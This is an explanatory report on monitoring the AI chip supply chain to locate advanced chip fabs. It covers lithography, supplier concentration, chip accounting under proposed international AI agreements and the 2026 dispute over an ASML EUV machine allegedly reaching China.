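# Monitoring the chip supply chain to find where advanced AI chips are made

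## How an AI chip is made, and what verification has to establish

Monitoring the AI chip supply chain means tracking the machines, materials and components that chip factories depend on, to work out where those factories are and how much they could produce. Interest in this comes from proposals for international agreements that would limit the computing power available for AI. An AI chip is a processor for training or running AI models, usually packaged with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the largest AI systems need many thousands of them. Parties to such an agreement would have to know how many of these chips exist, which would require knowing every factory that can make them.

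*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why monitoring focuses on hardware. Chips are physical objects that an inspector can count and a seller can withhold, whereas people can easily copy and share data, algorithms and trained models. A small number of firms also dominate several steps in chip production. Among other policies, the paper explores an international registry of AI chips. A registry would miss the output of any factory its keepers did not know about, so its completeness depends heavily on which production steps a few firms actually control.

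### From a design to a printed wafer

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Nvidia, one of the largest designers of AI chips, is a "fabless" company, which means it designs and sells chips, such as its data-centre processors, but pays other companies to make them. ASML's *How microchips are made* contrasts fabless companies with foundries, which manufacture under contract (Taiwan's TSMC is the largest), and with integrated manufacturers such as Intel and Samsung, which both design and make chips. ASML is the Dutch company that builds most of the world's lithography machines, which print patterns on chips.

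Nvidia's engineers lay out billions of transistors in specialised design software, which leaves little for an outside observer to track. Software and intellectual property are easier to transfer than machines, as Lin points out in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, a survey of chokepoints in chip production. American firms held 96% of the design software market around 2021, but China, South Korea and several European countries had meaningful shares of chip design.

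The physical trail starts with the masks. A mask, or reticle, is a plate that carries the blueprint for one printed pattern. A chip needs many masks because light prints a flat image and the chip is three-dimensional, with transistors at the bottom and many levels of wiring above. According to ASML, a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Each must line up with the one beneath it to within nanometres (billionths of a metre).

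The foundry works on wafers, discs of very pure silicon usually 300 mm across, and sends each wafer round much the same circuit of machines for every layer. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of the company's annual report for 2025, sets out the circuit:

1. A deposition tool lays down a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material.
2. A machine known as a track coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical.
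3. The lithography machine projects the mask's pattern onto the resist, shrinking it on the way.
4. Baking and developing fix the pattern in the resist.
5. An etching tool uses reactive gases to cut away the excess material.
6. For some layers, an implanter fires ions into the silicon to tune how well it conducts.
7. The remaining resist comes off, and the wafer goes back to the start.

Turning a blank wafer into finished chips can take up to six months. A fab needs several kinds of specialised machine besides the lithography equipment that gets most of the publicity, and each kind has its own makers.

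### Two kinds of light, and the names of the nodes

The fineness of a printed pattern follows a rule that engineers call the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest structure the machine can print. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, describes how well the optics gather and focus that light, and k₁ is a factor that engineers reduce by refining the process.

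An immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machine uses 193 nm laser light and keeps a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer. The water raises the numerical aperture to about 1.35, compared with a maximum of 1 for a lens in air. An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine uses 13.5 nm light. Glass absorbs this light, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses, with an aperture of 0.33 in the standard model. Dividing wavelength by aperture gives roughly 143 nm for immersion and 41 nm for EUV, so at the same k₁ the EUV machine prints features about three and a half times finer. ASML's newest EUV platform has an aperture of 0.55, which lowers this ratio to about 25 nm.

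Chipmakers name their manufacturing generations, or process nodes, in nanometres, such as 28 nm, 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm. Smaller numbers mean denser chips, but the names long ago stopped matching any measured dimension. For example, with k₁ at a demanding 0.3, the formula gives a standard EUV machine a limit of about 12 nm, yet manufacturers use it to make "3 nm" chips.

A chip's node still depends on the kind of lithography machine used to make it. Immersion machines print 28 nm-class features in a single exposure, according to ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), and can reach 7 nm by multi-patterning, or printing one dense layer in several exposures. Standard EUV machines made the 5 nm and 3 nm generations possible, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. These generations matter most for AI. Epoch AI, a research group that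 estimates how many components the leading AI chip designers use, tracks wafers from TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm classes.

Finding an EUV machine shows that a plant can make advanced chips of some sort, but they may not be AI chips, since makers of memory chips buy EUV machines too. Advanced fabs also contain DUV machines, because they reserve EUV for the finest layers and print most of the others with DUV. Failing to find an EUV machine does not rule out advanced chips, since a manufacturer willing to accept more masks, process steps and defects can make some of them with immersion DUV machines alone.

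### Testing, memory, packaging and the server

Once the last layer is finished, the wafer carries a grid of dies, each a potential chip. The manufacturer tests the dies electrically, because even a slight misprint can ruin one, and cuts them apart with a diamond saw. Li (2023) writes in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* that some wafers hold thousands of chips and others only a few dozen. AI processors are very large, so the number per wafer is at the low end of that range.

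The die still needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Separate memory fabs, usually owned by other companies, make the HBM. TSMC joins processor and memory using CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which puts the dies and the memory stacks in a single package. Server makers then mount the packages on boards, alongside ordinary processors, storage, networking and cooling, and the servers go to a data centre.

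Epoch AI regards logic wafers (which carry processors rather than memory), CoWoS packaging and HBM as the three main bottlenecks in AI chip production. It estimates that at the end of September 2025, some of Nvidia's Blackwell processors had left the fab but were still waiting for packaging and memory. A count of finished chips at that time would have missed them. Establishing where an AI chip was made requires identifying at least three sites: the logic fab, the memory fab and the packaging plant.

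### Sole suppliers and concentrated markets

ASML describes itself in its annual report as the world's only manufacturer of EUV machines. *Financial performance*, from the same report, records sales of 48 EUV machines in 2025, compared with 279 DUV machines of all types. Anyone with access to ASML's sales records could in principle list every EUV machine it has ever sold.

ASML is also close to being the only supplier of immersion DUV machines, with Nikon of Japan the only other established maker. Nikon sold 11 immersion machines in the year to March 2024, and ASML was claiming roughly 90% of the market in early 2025 (van Gerven, 2025, *Nikon aims to challenge ASML's dominance in ArF immersion*). Nikon sold none in its 2026 fiscal year, according to van Gerven (2026), in *Nikon aims to win back ArF litho business*, who adds that a rival's machine must align its layers with ones an ASML machine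 has already printed, which is awkward to do. Nikon is still developing a new model and hopes to deliver a prototype by 2027.

A Chinese maker of immersion machines emerged in July 2026. The Straits Times (2026), in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools*, identifies it as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (James, 2026) gives the expected output as about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT as first customers. Because the reports rely on unnamed sources and concern planned deliveries, they are stronger evidence that production has begun than that any machine is printing chips in volume. They still suggest faster progress than the AI Futures Project expected a month earlier,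 when, according to ChinaTechNews, it forecast commercial-scale Chinese immersion machines in the mid-2030s and put ASML's share of the market at 98.7%.

Someone looking for fabs needs a complete list of machines, so market share is a poor guide to which suppliers matter. Five machines would barely register as a market share, and a supplier with 2% of sales might equip a fab that appears in nobody else's records. If that supplier and its customers are in the same country, foreign governments may see none of the transactions unless an agreement gives them access to the supplier's records.

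Estimates of TSMC's share of chipmaking depend heavily on what analysts count. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* gives TSMC 75% of the foundry market, counting both old and new nodes but not listing Intel. IDC (2026), using a broader definition of the industry, expected TSMC's share to reach 44% in 2026. Neither figure measures TSMC's share of AI chip production. Three companies compete at the most advanced node. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, with TSMC's first due in the third.

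The ranking of HBM makers changes faster than the set of companies that make it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) showed SK Hynix well ahead in the second quarter of 2026. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (Kwon, 2026) reports an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion in HBM sales to $7.6 billion. Bernstein's analysts derived the estimate from South Korean export statistics for the provinces where each company makes or packages its memory, a modest example of inferring a factory's output from trade data.

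The definition matters most for packaging, where it changes which firms lead. TSMC controls essentially all CoWoS capacity, but MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map*, which is undated, lists ASE of Taiwan, Amkor of the United States and JCET of China as the leading firms in packaging and testing generally. The equipment shares in the table are old, and Chinese toolmakers may well have gained ground since.

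| Stage | Suppliers and shares | Date | Market | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced masks | Japan 53%, United States 40%, Taiwan 7% | around 2021 | Concentrated | Lin |
| Resist tracks | Screen and Tokyo Electron 96% | around 2021 | Concentrated | Lin |
| Plasma deposition tools | Applied Materials and Lam Research 91% | around 2021 | Concentrated | Lin |
| Dry etching of conductors | Applied Materials and Lam Research 84%, Hitachi and Tokyo Electron 16% | around 2021 | Concentrated | Lin |
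| EUV machines | ASML 100% | 2025 | Sole supplier | Tom's Hardware |
| Immersion DUV machines | ASML roughly 90% | February 2025 | Concentrated | van Gerven |
| Foundry work, all nodes | TSMC 75%, Samsung 6%, SMIC 5% | third quarter 2026 | Concentrated | Counterpoint Research |
| HBM | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | second quarter 2026 | Concentrated | Counterpoint Research |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC, essentially all | 2025 | Close to a sole supplier | Epoch AI |

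Electron-beam and laser tools can also draw a pattern straight onto a wafer, without a mask or the big lithography machines. Lin describes them as too slow for mass production but economical for prototypes and small batches, so they matter little to a count of millions of chips.

### Declared fabs, undeclared fabs and completeness

Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it, using evidence that does not depend on their word. For AI chips, it would probably begin with a declaration, in which each party reports its fabs and their output to the others. An undeclared fab is one left out of this declaration, either because the party is hiding it or because the party disputes that the agreement covers it.

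Inspectors can test whether a declaration is accurate by visiting the sites it lists, but these visits can't establish that the list is complete. Suppose a country declares four fabs, and inspectors visit all four, count the machines, compare wafers received with chips shipped, and find that every figure agrees. If the country also runs a fifth fab with its own staff and supplies, the findings at the declared sites will be the same, unless something there, such as a stray delivery note, reveals it. However thorough the visits, the matching figures therefore give no reason to think that a fifth fab does or doesn't exist.

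The omission could be serious even if the plant were small. Suppose the fifth fab processed 2,000 wafers a month, which is a little over 1% of the 165,000 that IDC gives as TSMC's monthly target at 3 nm. If each wafer held 60 dies and half of them worked, the fab would make 720,000 processors a year.

Suppliers' records are more useful here, because they would look different if the fifth fab existed. Suppose lithography companies report delivering 70 machines to the country and the inspectors find 60 in the declared fabs. The records don't show where the missing ten are. Some may be in storage, and others may have been scrapped or used for spare parts. But the country now has to account for ten machines, and the inspectors can start looking from the delivery records. If a domestic manufacturer had built those ten machines and reported none of them, the inspectors would have found 60 machines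 and 60 recorded deliveries, with no discrepancy to pursue.

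## Two proposed agreements that depend on counting every new chip

Two detailed proposals for limiting AI would need this kind of accounting worldwide. One is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban large training runs until researchers had solved the main safety problems. The other is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released in July 2026. The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and offers it as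 a recommendation rather than a prediction. The treaty would hold AI capabilities roughly where they are, while Plan A would let them rise under an agreed ceiling. Under either agreement, each government would have to know where almost all of the other's AI chips were.

Both proposals measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* converts other chips to this unit by dividing their specified number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. The draft treaty would require any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations a chip performs) and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. At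 half their rated speed, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a group small enough to escape monitoring could not practically complete a banned run.

### Following a chip from the fab to the data centre

Under Article VI of the draft, the agreement's technical body would monitor every facility that makes AI chips or could make them, including the fabs that produce logic dies and HBM and the plants that test and package chips and assemble servers. It would then track each chip through every sale and transfer until the owner installed it in a declared facility.

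Monitoring has to start at the fab because dies can go missing before they become finished chips. Inspectors might put cameras on the production line, count parts at successive stages and check the scrap. If 10,000 working dies left the testing floor and 9,500 processors came out of the packaging plant, the inspectors would expect to see 500 rejects and watch them be destroyed.

The article also covers the key inputs to chip production, so that nobody can build a supply chain the inspectors don't know about. Scher and colleagues suggest including EUV machines from the start. They judge the whole supply chain narrow enough to monitor, because TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic dies and probably only two or three plants run the 5 nm process used for most AI chips. They concede that China has an emerging supply chain, which has developed further since they wrote, as China has begun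 making its own immersion DUV machines.

If the technical body cannot monitor a plant, paragraph 2 would halt the plant's production of AI chips until it can. Manufacturers would have a strong reason to cooperate, because they would lose revenue during the halt. This would not stop an unreported fab, because no one would know to order a halt. A plant that closed or switched to other products would stay under supervision during the change, which should make it harder to remove its machines unnoticed.

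Negotiators would still have to define an AI chip, a task the draft leaves to an annex. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors will struggle to tell what a chip does from its appearance. (Under a 1987 missile treaty, inspectors could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles leaving a former missile plant, but processors are small and look much alike.) They expect today's AI chips to stand out by their large HBM capacity and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, the main operation in AI workloads. Inspectors would need access to the package or the design to check for these features, which could change in later chips.

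### A stricter rule for machines than for chips

Sales of AI chips between parties to the agreement would carry a presumption of approval, but each sale of chipmaking equipment would need the consensus of an Executive Council. The council's initial members are the United States and China, so either government could block a sale. The council would consider how likely the buyer was to divert the equipment or withdraw from the agreement. Countries outside the agreement would face a presumption of denial for both chips and equipment.

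Scher and colleagues justify the difference by how long each item stays useful. An AI chip typically lasts only a few years, but a fab can produce chips for many. They worry that a country could join the agreement, build up a chip industry with imported machines, and then leave. Paragraph 7 addresses the same danger by letting the council cap annual output. A cap would let a party replace ageing chips and expand modestly, but not accumulate enough hardware for a quick "breakout", an attempt to build superintelligence before anyone else can intervene.

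Paragraph 6 leaves a gap in these rules because it would let parties trade equipment for non-AI advanced chips without restriction, and the same EUV machine can print processors for both phones and data centres. If the annex classified machines by the buyer's stated purpose, a fab could import one for phone chips and later change what it made. Classifying them by capability would close the gap, but it would also give the council a veto over much of the ordinary chip industry's investment.

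### Plan A and the missing 1.5%

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan who speaks only for himself, describes a similar system. The two governments would take joint control of newly made chips, locate all existing ones, and move them all into data centres that each side can audit. They would tell manufacturers such as TSMC, Intel and SMIC to supply only licensed customers, and would send auditors into the factories to check that they comply.

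Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, by the same writer, sets out the rules in more detail. Factories, buyers and data centres would all register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. Eventually the chips would carry software that allowed either government to stop them working. He compares this with American controls on medicines such as Xanax, whose manufacturers and pharmacies already register and accept inspections. The comparison is a fair guide to the burden on companies that comply, but it gives less assurance that every chip factory would register, because drug controls have never made illegal laboratories do so.

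He thinks establishing control over new chips would be easy and finding existing ones only slightly harder. Most existing chips are in enormous data centres that use a great deal of power, and investigators could trace the rest through customer records from Nvidia, TSMC and others. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips.

The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates how much computing power would go uncounted if China started diverting chips one year before the agreement and the United States carried out the plan's countermeasures, with both governments acting competently. With 80% confidence, it estimates that China would divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median came to about 1.5 million H100-equivalents soon after publication,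 without accounting for the chance that someone detects the project later.

The figure depends heavily on these assumptions. A longer head start or a less competent American effort would presumably raise it, while suspicious but ambiguous evidence might lead inspectors to some of the chips after all. Members of the project had different intuitions about the model and remain substantially uncertain about it. They still conclude from it that a secret project of this size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate is one reason Plan A aims to finish its work within ten or twenty years.

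### Taiwan's fabs

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced logic dies, but its place in either agreement would be awkward because China claims it as its own territory and most governments do not recognise it as a state. Article VI's trade rules depend on whether a buyer is inside a "Party State". If the agreement treated Taiwan as outside, TSMC would face a presumption of denial whenever it ordered a new machine, and Taiwan would have no duty to admit inspectors. Beijing would object to Taiwan signing as a state, and Taipei would object to China declaring Taiwan's fabs.

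The agreement could avoid this problem by attaching obligations to factories instead of governments. Paragraph 1 already refers to monitoring "facilities", and an annex could list TSMC's plants by name, set out agreed access for inspectors, and include a clause setting aside the question of sovereignty. Taiwan's authorities would still have to consent.

*Introducing Plan A* treats this as a minor difficulty, on the grounds that all the relevant factories are in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". The United States has considerable influence in Taiwan, but joint auditing would mean asking Taiwan to let Chinese officials into its most valuable factories, a much larger request than asking TSMC to check its customers' licences.

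### What happens when production goes unrecorded

Every other control in these agreements applies only to chips that somebody has already found. Inspectors can enforce a training limit at declared data centres, where they can examine the work, but not at a hidden cluster, however low the limit is. A secret project with 10,000 unrecorded H100s running at half speed could pass the treaty's 10²⁴ limit in about 28 hours.

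A chip register would also miss chips made in an undeclared fab. Article V of the draft would require each party to list the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of its chips, to update the list at least every 90 days, and to give 14 days' notice before moving any. These rules make it hard for a registered chip to disappear, but a chip from an undeclared fab would never have been registered.

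Checks on how owners use their chips have the same weakness. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips have done and lets inspectors confirm the records, for instance by rerunning some of the work. The operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a banned training run. Even a perfect account of the chips at that site reveals nothing about chips elsewhere.

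Technology built into chips could report their location or stop them when they lost permission to run, but a secret fab would leave it out. Scher and Thiergart point out that this approach also depends on a secure supply chain, since someone must make sure that each new chip contains the mechanism and resists tampering.

### Tracking chips or searching for data centres

Inspectors could instead look for the places where people use the chips. A large data centre is conspicuous and uses a lot of electricity, and Scher and colleagues think that anything above 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide. Intelligence agencies could probably find sites of around 10,000. It is unclear whether they could find sites of 1,000, and sites below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

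A cheat could exploit this by spreading the chips across more sites. Half a million H100s spread across 50 sites would put 10,000 at each, and a good intelligence service could find sites of that size. Nobody knows how many sites a search would find if the same chips were spread across 500, with 1,000 at each. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training, which coordinates chips in different places, to let many data centres work as one. This is one reason they favour tracking chips over relying on a search for secret data centres. Their other reasons include that chips are closer to the activity an agreement regulates and that relatively few companies can make them.

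According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and it used specialised AI chips in scattered locations. But a treaty meant to last for decades can't assume that decentralised runs will stay this small. Chips can also sit unpowered in a warehouse until their owner is ready to use them, and a search for data centres would miss them there.

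Scher and Thiergart recommend using both methods, though they expect chip tracking to be more reliable. Combining them makes sense because they fail in different ways. Supply records could show that 50,000 chips were missing but not where they were, and a satellite image of an unexplained building with new power lines might reveal the location.

Ordinary computers could provide a way around both methods, since neither agreement would register every phone and laptop. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that training one leading model would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers linked together, which no government could arrange in secret. The plan treats the danger as serious only if consumer chip production approaches roughly twice its present level, which would happen in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. It proposes that these chips then be taxed or redesigned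 so that they could not train AI.

### A worked chip balance

Inspectors calculate a chip balance by adding production to the opening stock, then subtracting the chips verified as destroyed and the chips they can find. The result is the number of chips unaccounted for.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, gives rough global figures. It projected that the global stock of AI chips would grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to 100 million H100-equivalents, which implies a starting stock of 10 million. The balance below treats all of that growth as production, assumes that nobody destroys any chips, and uses Plan A's 98.5% as the share that inspectors find.

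| Entry | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock, March 2025 | 10 million | AI 2027 |
| Plus production to December 2027 | 90 million | AI 2027 |
| Minus verified destruction | 0 | Assumption |
| Minus chips present | 98.5 million | 98.5% found, from Astral Codex Ten |
| Unaccounted for | 1.5 million | Calculated |

Scher guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under the MIRI treaty, but stresses that nobody knows. The remainder in the table is three times his upper figure and nearly 94,000 times the treaty's threshold of 16. If the owners could link all of these chips and run them at half speed, the chips would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 11 minutes. With 500,000 H100-equivalents, it would take 34 minutes.

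MIRI deliberately set the limit low enough that breaking it once would not be a catastrophe. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in 2025, took about three times as much computation as the limit allows. Still, the remainder that MIRI is willing to tolerate is far larger than a single prohibited cluster. Its treaty relies on other measures, including intelligence work, whistleblowers and restrictions on research, to stop anyone from using that remainder.

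Some of the remainder would be legal, because the treaty lets owners keep groups of chips below the threshold outside declared facilities. For example, 10,000 laboratories with ten H100s each would hold 100,000 chips that inspectors had never counted. Scher and colleagues do not expect many such chips. If there are many, the balance would need a separate entry for them, or someone could hide a secret stockpile among the legal chips.

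Production figures also contain errors. *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's list of recent research, reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with it, in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter. A 1% error in that figure would be 20,000 H100-equivalents, twice the bottom of Scher's range. Inspectors therefore can't use market estimates to account for every chip. They would need serial numbers from the factories. The draft treaty would also make each party count a broken chip as working until the technical body certified its destruction, so that nobody could explain a missing chip by saying it had been scrapped.

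The opening stock is even harder to count, because smuggling began long before any agreement. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of the country's computing power. Indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000 of these. That is about a quarter of what China obtained legally or made itself, which implies a legal and domestic stock of roughly 1.2 million.

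Suppose an agreement had started at the end of 2025, and China had declared those 1.2 million chips and hidden the rest. Inspectors whose opening figure covered only legal imports and domestic production would have reported no chips missing. If they had used Epoch AI's median, they would have found 660,000 missing. The uncertainty in the smuggling estimate alone is more than twice as wide as Scher's whole range.

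A worldwide balance would detect smuggled chips better than a national one, because a smuggled Nvidia chip usually begins as a recorded sale to a buyer in another country, where inspectors would find it missing. Chips from a secret fab have no such sales record.

Estimates of China's total also differ in what they count. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, puts China's stock at 4.6 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025, compared with 14.3 million in the United States. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.9 million H100-equivalents in China. Both could be right if the average accelerator there had about 40% of an H100's capacity, but they could also be wrong. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the question unanswered and approaches it in two ways, first by adding up chips from every source and then by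 working out how many China's AI models would need. A large gap between those totals would be worth investigating, though poor assumptions in either calculation could also produce one.

*Introducing Plan A* applies its 98.5% figure to China's own chips, but the supplement's range for a secret stock, 0.1% to 1.4%, is a share of the whole world's chips. At AI 2027's growth rate, the world would have had about 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and China's 1.9 million would be about a tenth of them. If China's share were the same when the agreement began, a secret stock at the top of the supplement's range would be about 14% of China's chips, and inspectors would have found only about 86% of them.

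Governments would also need a way to resolve disputes over chips that the count can't account for. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that the plan gives the two governments no procedure for settling disputes other than bargaining and threats. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present situation, and invited better proposals. The exchange was mainly about which uses of AI to prohibit, but a disputed chip count would raise the same problem. If 200,000 chips were missing, one government might see proof of a secret project and the other a bookkeeping error. MIRI's draft at least provides for challenge inspections, which would let the accusing government investigate on site.

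### Old chips, better algorithms and a ban on production

Production monitoring cannot find chips that left the factory before monitoring began, so the draft treaty has a separate process for those. Each party would have 120 days to locate its existing clusters and bring them into declared facilities. Scher and colleagues defend this step against people who doubt it is worth the trouble because new chips will soon outnumber old ones. They argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so a hidden cluster of 100,000 would still be dangerous after the world had built ten million more.

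Production monitoring remains just as important. A hidden stock that receives no new chips should shrink as chips fail, although Scher knows of no good estimate of how fast. An undeclared fab would make the stock grow instead. If each of the 720,000 processors a year from the small hidden fab in the earlier example matched an H100, one year's output would exceed the top of Scher's range.

Better algorithms are a more serious problem, because they make every hidden chip more useful. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the 16-chip threshold would have to fall to about five after one year and below two after two years to give the same protection. After four years, a hidden stock of 10,000 H100s could do what 810,000 could have done at the start. Progress can also come in jumps. The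 transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the required computation by a factor of about seven.

Factory inspection cannot prevent algorithmic advances that make hidden chips more useful, and the two proposals respond to this problem differently. MIRI's treaty would prohibit the research that produces such advances. Plan A would make AI research public and try to get most of its progress from additional computing power, which a secret project could not copy. Under Plan A, the size of a hidden stock therefore matters largely in relation to the legal stock, which keeps growing. Under MIRI's halt, legal projects stand still, so even a slow secret project could eventually overtake them, and the absolute size of the hidden stock matters more. Under both proposals, supply-chain monitoring limits only the number of chips to which a secret project could apply an algorithmic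 advance.

Scher and colleagues consider halting AI chip production altogether to be the fallback if monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved infeasible. Inspectors would no longer have to trace millions of chips to their buyers, because any newly made AI chip would be evidence of a violation. If governments also dismantled the existing stock and the industry behind it, a country that later broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give the others time to respond.

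The treaty permits production because AI chips have valuable uses that it does not aim to prevent, and because access to the chips gives countries a reason to join. A ban would also still require inspections. The fabs that make AI processors also make phone chips, so inspectors would have to keep checking their output unless governments closed them. Inspectors would also still need to look for undeclared fabs, without sales records from a legal trade to compare against.

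## ASML's record of its EUV machines, and the 2026 dispute over China

A list of ASML's EUV deliveries is a natural starting point for a list of the world's advanced fabs. Getting from one list to the other takes four premises:

1. Nobody can make the chips of concern without an EUV machine.
2. Every EUV machine comes from ASML.
3. Somebody knows where each of those machines is.
4. All the parties to an agreement can trust that knowledge.

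If all four are true, inspectors who visit every recorded location will find every fab that can make the chips. They will also find sites that make no AI chips, such as memory fabs and laboratories. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) includes a photograph of a partially assembled EUV machine at imec, a chip research centre in Belgium.

A list of advanced fabs based on ASML's records may omit a fab if advanced chips can be made without EUV machines, if another supplier makes EUV machines, or if ASML doesn't know where all of its machines are. Chinese manufacturers already make some advanced chips using only DUV machines, and a Chinese team has reportedly built a prototype EUV machine. In June 2026, after American officials told ASML that one of its EUV machines might be in China, a dispute broke out over whether the company knows where its machines are and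 whether a suspicious government should believe it.

### The ban on EUV exports to China

China is the one major chipmaking country where ASML's record should show no working EUV machines. The Netherlands has blocked their sale to China since 2019, when the first Trump administration pressed it to do so, according to DutchNews' *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026). The ban was originally based on the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 governments coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. SMIC, China's largest foundry, bought one EUV machine, but the machine never left the Netherlands, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*.

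The Dutch government enforces the ban through export licences. Its rules specify which equipment needs a licence, based on either the technology it uses or its performance, as CSIS's *Updated Dutch Export Controls* explains. In September 2023 the government extended the rules to ASML's more advanced DUV machines.

In Techzine's *ASML supplied essential component to military institute in China*, the Dutch foreign ministry argues that a machine needs all its components but that only some are strategically important. Exporters can ship the others without a licence, so licensing files would be a poor guide to where ordinary parts went, though they should show where a complete EUV machine went.

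Under a total ban, inspectors who found an EUV machine in a Chinese fab would know it was there illegally, whatever it was making. MIRI's draft treaty would allow the Executive Council to approve a sale to China. If it did, inspectors would have to tell approved machines from unapproved ones.

### What Washington alleged in June 2026

On 19 June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had raised concerns with ASML's leaders in a series of meetings. *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, by Shah, Dey and Peverieri, says he was worried that an EUV machine may have reached China. DutchNews reported a stronger version, in which he told the executives that Washington believed one could be operating there.

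Other senior officials separately told Bloomberg, on condition of anonymity, that they had information that ASML had exported equipment associated with EUV machines, including systems for transporting them. They declined to show any evidence because it was too sensitive, and the Commerce Department did not answer Bloomberg's repeated questions about whether it had proof. Good evidence about the transport equipment would have been a reason to look for an EUV machine in China, but it would not have established that one was there.

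ASML denied both allegations. It said it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor any component, module or equipment "specially designed" for one. The denial covers only what ASML itself shipped, and it excludes general-purpose parts. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reports that many industry experts thought it highly unlikely that a whole machine had reached China. Some believed that related components could have arrived through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. Others suspected that the real American complaint was about DUV equipment, most of which ASML could still legally sell to China.

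Bloomberg described an internal ASML presentation that listed 314 EUV machines in operation worldwide and 26 retired, with none in China. ASML told American officials that it knew the exact location of all 340.

Outsiders can roughly check that total against ASML's annual reports, which record sales of 302 EUV machines from 2018 to 2025. That leaves 38 for the years before 2018 and the first half of 2026, which is plausible because ASML sold few machines in the early years. The check is too rough to detect one missing machine, partly because ASML sometimes records a sale in a later year than the delivery. Both figures also come from ASML, but auditors examine its accounts, and hiding a sale would require keeping a payment of more than $200 million out of them.

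The Dutch government mostly took ASML's side. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in late June to defend Dutch enforcement, and on 2 July he told The Economist that his government was not investigating the claim. A note prepared for him the next day, Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (2026), described the Bloomberg article as sharing rumours. In *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament on 10 July that the authorities act when they have grounds to and had none at present. He declined to answer a member's question about whether the United States had supplied concrete evidence.

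His reply is weak evidence either way. He could have written the same thing whether his government had received nothing from Washington or had received intelligence and found it unconvincing. People briefed on the allegation told The Economist that it was "unverified" yet "not unfounded", which is just as hard to interpret.

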